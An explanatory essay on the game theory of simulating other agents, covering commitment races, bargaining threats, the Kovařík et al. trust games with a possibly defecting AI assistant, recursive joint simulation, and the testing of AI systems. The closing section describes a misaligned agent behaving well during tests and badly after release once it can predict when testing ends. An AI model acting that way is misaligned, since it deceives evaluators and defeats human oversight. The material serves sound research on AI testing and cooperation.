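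### When both players refuse to look

Suppose that each player can either write 9 without looking or try to simulate the other and make the best reply. If both try to simulate, neither can finish, so assume that they give up and write 5. One player's winnings are then:

| | Other writes 9 without looking | Other tries to simulate |
|---|---|---|
| Write 9 without looking | $0 | $9 |
| Try to simulate | $1 | $5 |

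A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. This game has two lopsided equilibria, in which one player writes 9 and the other settles for $1. In a third, symmetric equilibrium, each player writes 9 without simulating the other 80 percent of the time and tries to simulate the rest of the time. Writing 9 then earns an average of 0.2 × $9, or $1.80, and trying to simulate earns 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $5, which is also $1.80. The players' demands clash 64 percent of the time, and each player averages $1.80 when both could have had $5.

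A clash is less likely if the players agree about who is better at predicting. Economists have modelled this with a game in which two people want to meet but prefer different places. In their model, the players coordinate more often if they both think one of them is the more sophisticated reasoner, and they tend to meet where the *less* sophisticated one prefers.

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes a general form of this danger. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their situation came about. Such agents give in to credible threats when resisting would be worse for them, and they make threats when they expect others to give in. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same.

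Winning such a race depends on committing before learning, or working out, what the other agent will do, not on committing first in clock time. Agents therefore have a reason to commit after very little thought, even though they would all be better off if everyone thought for longer. Kokotajlo adds that adopting UDT is like making a great many commitments at once.

Agents that only want to defend themselves can also clash. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. The two solutions can differ, so each system may see the other as a bully, and they end up at war.

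Kokotajlo wasn't certain that commitment races would be a serious problem, but thought the stakes were high enough to justify much more work on them. People are partly protected because they are bad at binding themselves to commitments. *The Commitment Races problem* mentions a toddler who used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She couldn't have carried out the threat, but a program that can rewrite its own code might be able to carry out a similar one.

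Derek Parfit discussed a related case in 1984. Two people share a desert island, and one enslaves the other by threatening to blow up the island. The slave escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats, and by making this obvious. Later the master forgets and threatens to set off the bomb over a coconut. The slave ignores the threat, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it that time. Some defenders of causal decision theory take the same view of one-boxing.

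### Giving way only some of the time

Yudkowsky thought that sensible agents wouldn't let a rival win by committing first. Suppose he and another person have $10 to divide, and the other person demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing otherwise. If Yudkowsky considers $5 fair, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns the other person slightly less than $5 on average, so they would have done better to ask for $5.

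An agent could use this rule in the number-writing game after simulating the person. When it doesn't give way, it writes a number large enough to leave both players with nothing.

| Person writes | Agent gives way with probability just under | Person's average | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | Just under $5 | About $3.33 |
| 8 | 62.5% | Just under $5 | About $1.25 |
| 9 | 56% | Just under $5 | About $0.56 |

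An agent known to follow this rule can simulate the person safely, because the person no longer gains by demanding more than $5. Against someone who writes 9 anyway, the rule costs the agent about 44 cents on average compared with always giving way. The rule also makes honest disagreements less damaging, since the deal fails only about one time in six if the person sincerely believes that $6 is fair.

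Wei Dai, who had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, didn't see how to turn this answer into a general decision theory. He thought agents might just try to win the races as cleverly as they could. Yudkowsky agreed that he couldn't derive his rule from first principles.

Another commenter pointed out that the other side can use the same method. A player who thinks $9 is a fair share could adopt a policy of punishing anyone who thinks $5 is fair. Each policy is meant to change the other player's behaviour, and each fails against someone who has already committed. I find this a persuasive objection to the claim that rational agents will always avoid such conflicts. But it doesn't show that conflict is likely, since a player who expects others to resist has less reason to make extreme demands.

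Another reply was that commitments work only on people who can see them. If a driver in Chicken wears a blindfold, the other driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel. Refusing to simulate another player has the same effect. Kokotajlo answered that wearing a blindfold is itself like making a commitment, because the driver has decided to act on prior beliefs in the hope that the other driver will notice and adapt. Two blindfolded drivers may still crash if each expects the other to swerve.

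Kokotajlo later suggested refusing more selectively. An agent could keep thinking about most things, including how to bargain well, but avoid working out what particular rivals will demand until it has chosen a bargaining policy. This would let it commit with more knowledge than an agent that rushes to commit. It would still have to recognise the dangerous calculations before doing them. Another proposal is to make every commitment binding only after a fixed period, so that players can withdraw demands that clash. Without further rules, though, the players might race to make the last decision before the deadline.

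### Paying to simulate

The number-writing game has no penalty for simulation. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can learn what the other will do in exchange for a deduction from their payoff.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and can hire an AI assistant from a company called Bobble to manage it. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share equally. If Bobble has told it to defect, it takes the savings and the profit. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to simulate the assistant and find out which instruction it has. She then trusts it only if it will cooperate. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the game is:

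| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts without looking | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice simulates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Alice is in a similar position to Newcomb's predictor. Her trusting Bobble is like the predictor filling the box, and Bobble defecting is like the player taking both boxes. Unlike the predictor, Alice has to pay for her prediction, and she loses her savings if she trusts a defector.

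Without simulation, Alice walks out in every equilibrium. If simulation is available, suppose that Bobble defects with probability d. Trusting without looking is worth

25 × (1 − d) − 100 × d = 25 − 125d,

and simulating is worth

25 × (1 − d) − 7 = 18 − 25d.

These are equal when d = 0.07. If Bobble defected less often, Alice would save the fee and trust it without simulating it. If it defected more often, she would always simulate it, and defecting would earn Bobble nothing.

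Now let t be the probability that Alice trusts Bobble without simulating it, and suppose she simulates it the rest of the time. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating, whether or not Alice simulates it, and 150 × t on average by defecting. These are equal when t = 1/6. So Alice simulates five times in six and Bobble defects 7 percent of the time, which is the solution Kovařík and colleagues give. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

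In 93 percent of cases Alice trusts a cooperative assistant, in about 6 percent she pays for a simulation and discovers a defector, and in slightly more than 1 percent she trusts a defector and loses her savings.

Alice's only reason for sometimes refusing to simulate is to save the fee. She would do better if she could show Bobble that she was committed to simulating slightly more than five times in six. Bobble would then always cooperate, and Alice would average almost $19,170. She can't get this result without a binding promise, because if Bobble always cooperated, she would be tempted to stop paying for simulations.

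The cost of simulation affects Bobble's behaviour, but not how often Alice simulates:

| Cost of simulating | Alice simulates | Bobble defects | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5 times in 6 | 1% | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 5 times in 6 | 7% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 5 times in 6 | 15% | $6,250 | $25,000 |

Alice has to simulate often enough to make Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and how often that is depends only on Bobble's payoffs. If simulating costs more than $20,000, in equilibrium she walks out without simulating.

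Cheap simulation doesn't guarantee cooperation either. At a cost of $7,000, the game also has equilibria in which Bobble defects at least 72 percent of the time. Bobble then cooperates too rarely for simulating it to be worth the fee, so Alice walks out. Because Bobble gets nothing whatever it does, it has no reason to change.

### Who gains from simulation

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can help both players when it lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount and the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who can be simulated. If both players would do better when that player can make a binding, visible choice than in any equilibrium of the original game, and a technical condition about ties holds, then the game with simulation has an equilibrium that both prefer.

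In other games, simulation can help one player and harm the other. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can help only the simulator. It can also harm the simulator, even when it is free and voluntary, as in this game:

| | Other player chooses left | Other player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator chooses up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator chooses down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The simulator's payoff comes first. Without simulation, the other player always does better by choosing left, so the simulator chooses down and gets 2. Free simulation adds a second equilibrium, in which the other player chooses right, expecting the simulator to see this and choose up. The simulator then gets 1 instead of 2, and the other player gets 2 instead of 1. The person who writes 9 in Slepnev's game exploits the agent in the same way.

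This depends on a simulator always making the best reply to what it finds. Kovařík and colleagues assume this to simplify their first study, and note that it limits their results. A simulator known to choose down regardless of what it finds would still get its 2, because the other player would then do better by choosing left.

Simulation can also leave both players worse off. In another example, two people can start a business that earns them 100 each. One of them protects the money with a four-letter password. Without simulation, the other has almost no chance of guessing it and won't try, since a wrong guess means jail. If simulating the first person were easy, the other could learn the password and steal the money. The first person foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

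In some games, the players cooperate only if simulation is neither free nor too expensive. This can happen when never simulating would be unfair to the simulator, always simulating would be unfair to the other player, and either player can refuse to play.

### When the simulator cannot predict the coin

Alice's programmer learns exactly what the assistant will do, even if it chooses at random. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues consider a simulator who learns only the probability of each action.

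Their trust game pays 20 to each player if Bob's robot cooperates. If Alice trusts the robot and it defects, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Simulating costs her 2.

Suppose Bob plans to use a robot that always cooperates. He can do better with one that cooperates 99 percent of the time, because Alice will still trust it after simulating. For the same reason, he can keep lowering the rate to about 83.3 percent, where Alice gains nothing on average by trusting the robot. But then she can't recover the cost of simulating, so she won't simulate, and the only equilibrium is for her to walk out.

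The agent that one-boxes 51 percent of the time uses a similar trick in Newcomb's problem, but the predictor keeps filling the box because it loses nothing when it is wrong. Alice has her own money at stake, so she stops playing.

Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust the robot partially. Suppose partial trust gives both players 10 if the robot cooperates, while Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25 if it defects. If the robot cooperates less than about 88 percent of the time, Alice prefers partial trust, which is worse for Bob, so he has a reason not to go below that rate. At 88 percent, full trust is worth almost 6 to Alice, which is more than the cost of simulating. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88 percent robot and occasionally sends one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes gives partial trust without simulating.

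Both players can also do better if the simulator learns only the probabilities of the other player's acts than if it learns the exact act. A randomly generated password stays secret from a simulator who can't predict the random numbers, so the business partners can cooperate. But this kind of simulation never produces an equilibrium that is better for both players if the simulated player sees the simulator's act before choosing its own.

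### Players who may be inside the simulation

In these trust games, only one player can simulate the other. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, let two players watch a simulation of themselves before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. A single simulation doesn't help them cooperate, because players who have watched one know they are real and so defect.

The result changes if the simulated players also watch a simulation, and so on down. To make sure that the process ends, the device refuses to start another simulation 1 percent of the time. Players at every level then have only a 1 percent chance of being the real ones. Suppose both follow the rule "cooperate unless a simulation showed someone defecting". With payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 3 for defecting alone, defecting is worth

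0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02,

because a simulated defection leads the real players to defect. Cooperating is worth 2, so both cooperate.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this set-up is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly without a known end. It therefore allows unfair agreements as well as fair ones. For example, one player could threaten to defect permanently unless the other accepts being exploited whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by 10.

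*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) applies the same idea to AI testing, which it models as a game between an evaluator and an AI system whose aims may differ from the evaluator's. If the system can't tell a test from real use, it is like a player who can't remember whether the test has already happened.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) studies problems in which a tester releases an agent only if it behaves well in every simulation. Suppose that good behaviour after release is worth 1 to the agent, bad behaviour is worth 3, and failing a test is worth nothing. The agent can't distinguish the situations, so it behaves well with the same probability r in all of them. With one test, its expected payoff is

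r × (r × 1 + (1 − r) × 3),

which is highest when r = 0.75. With two tests, the first r becomes r², and the agent does best to behave well every time. Repeated testing can therefore discipline an agent whose aims differ from the tester's. But if the agent could simulate the tester and work out when the tests would end, it could behave well until then and badly afterwards.
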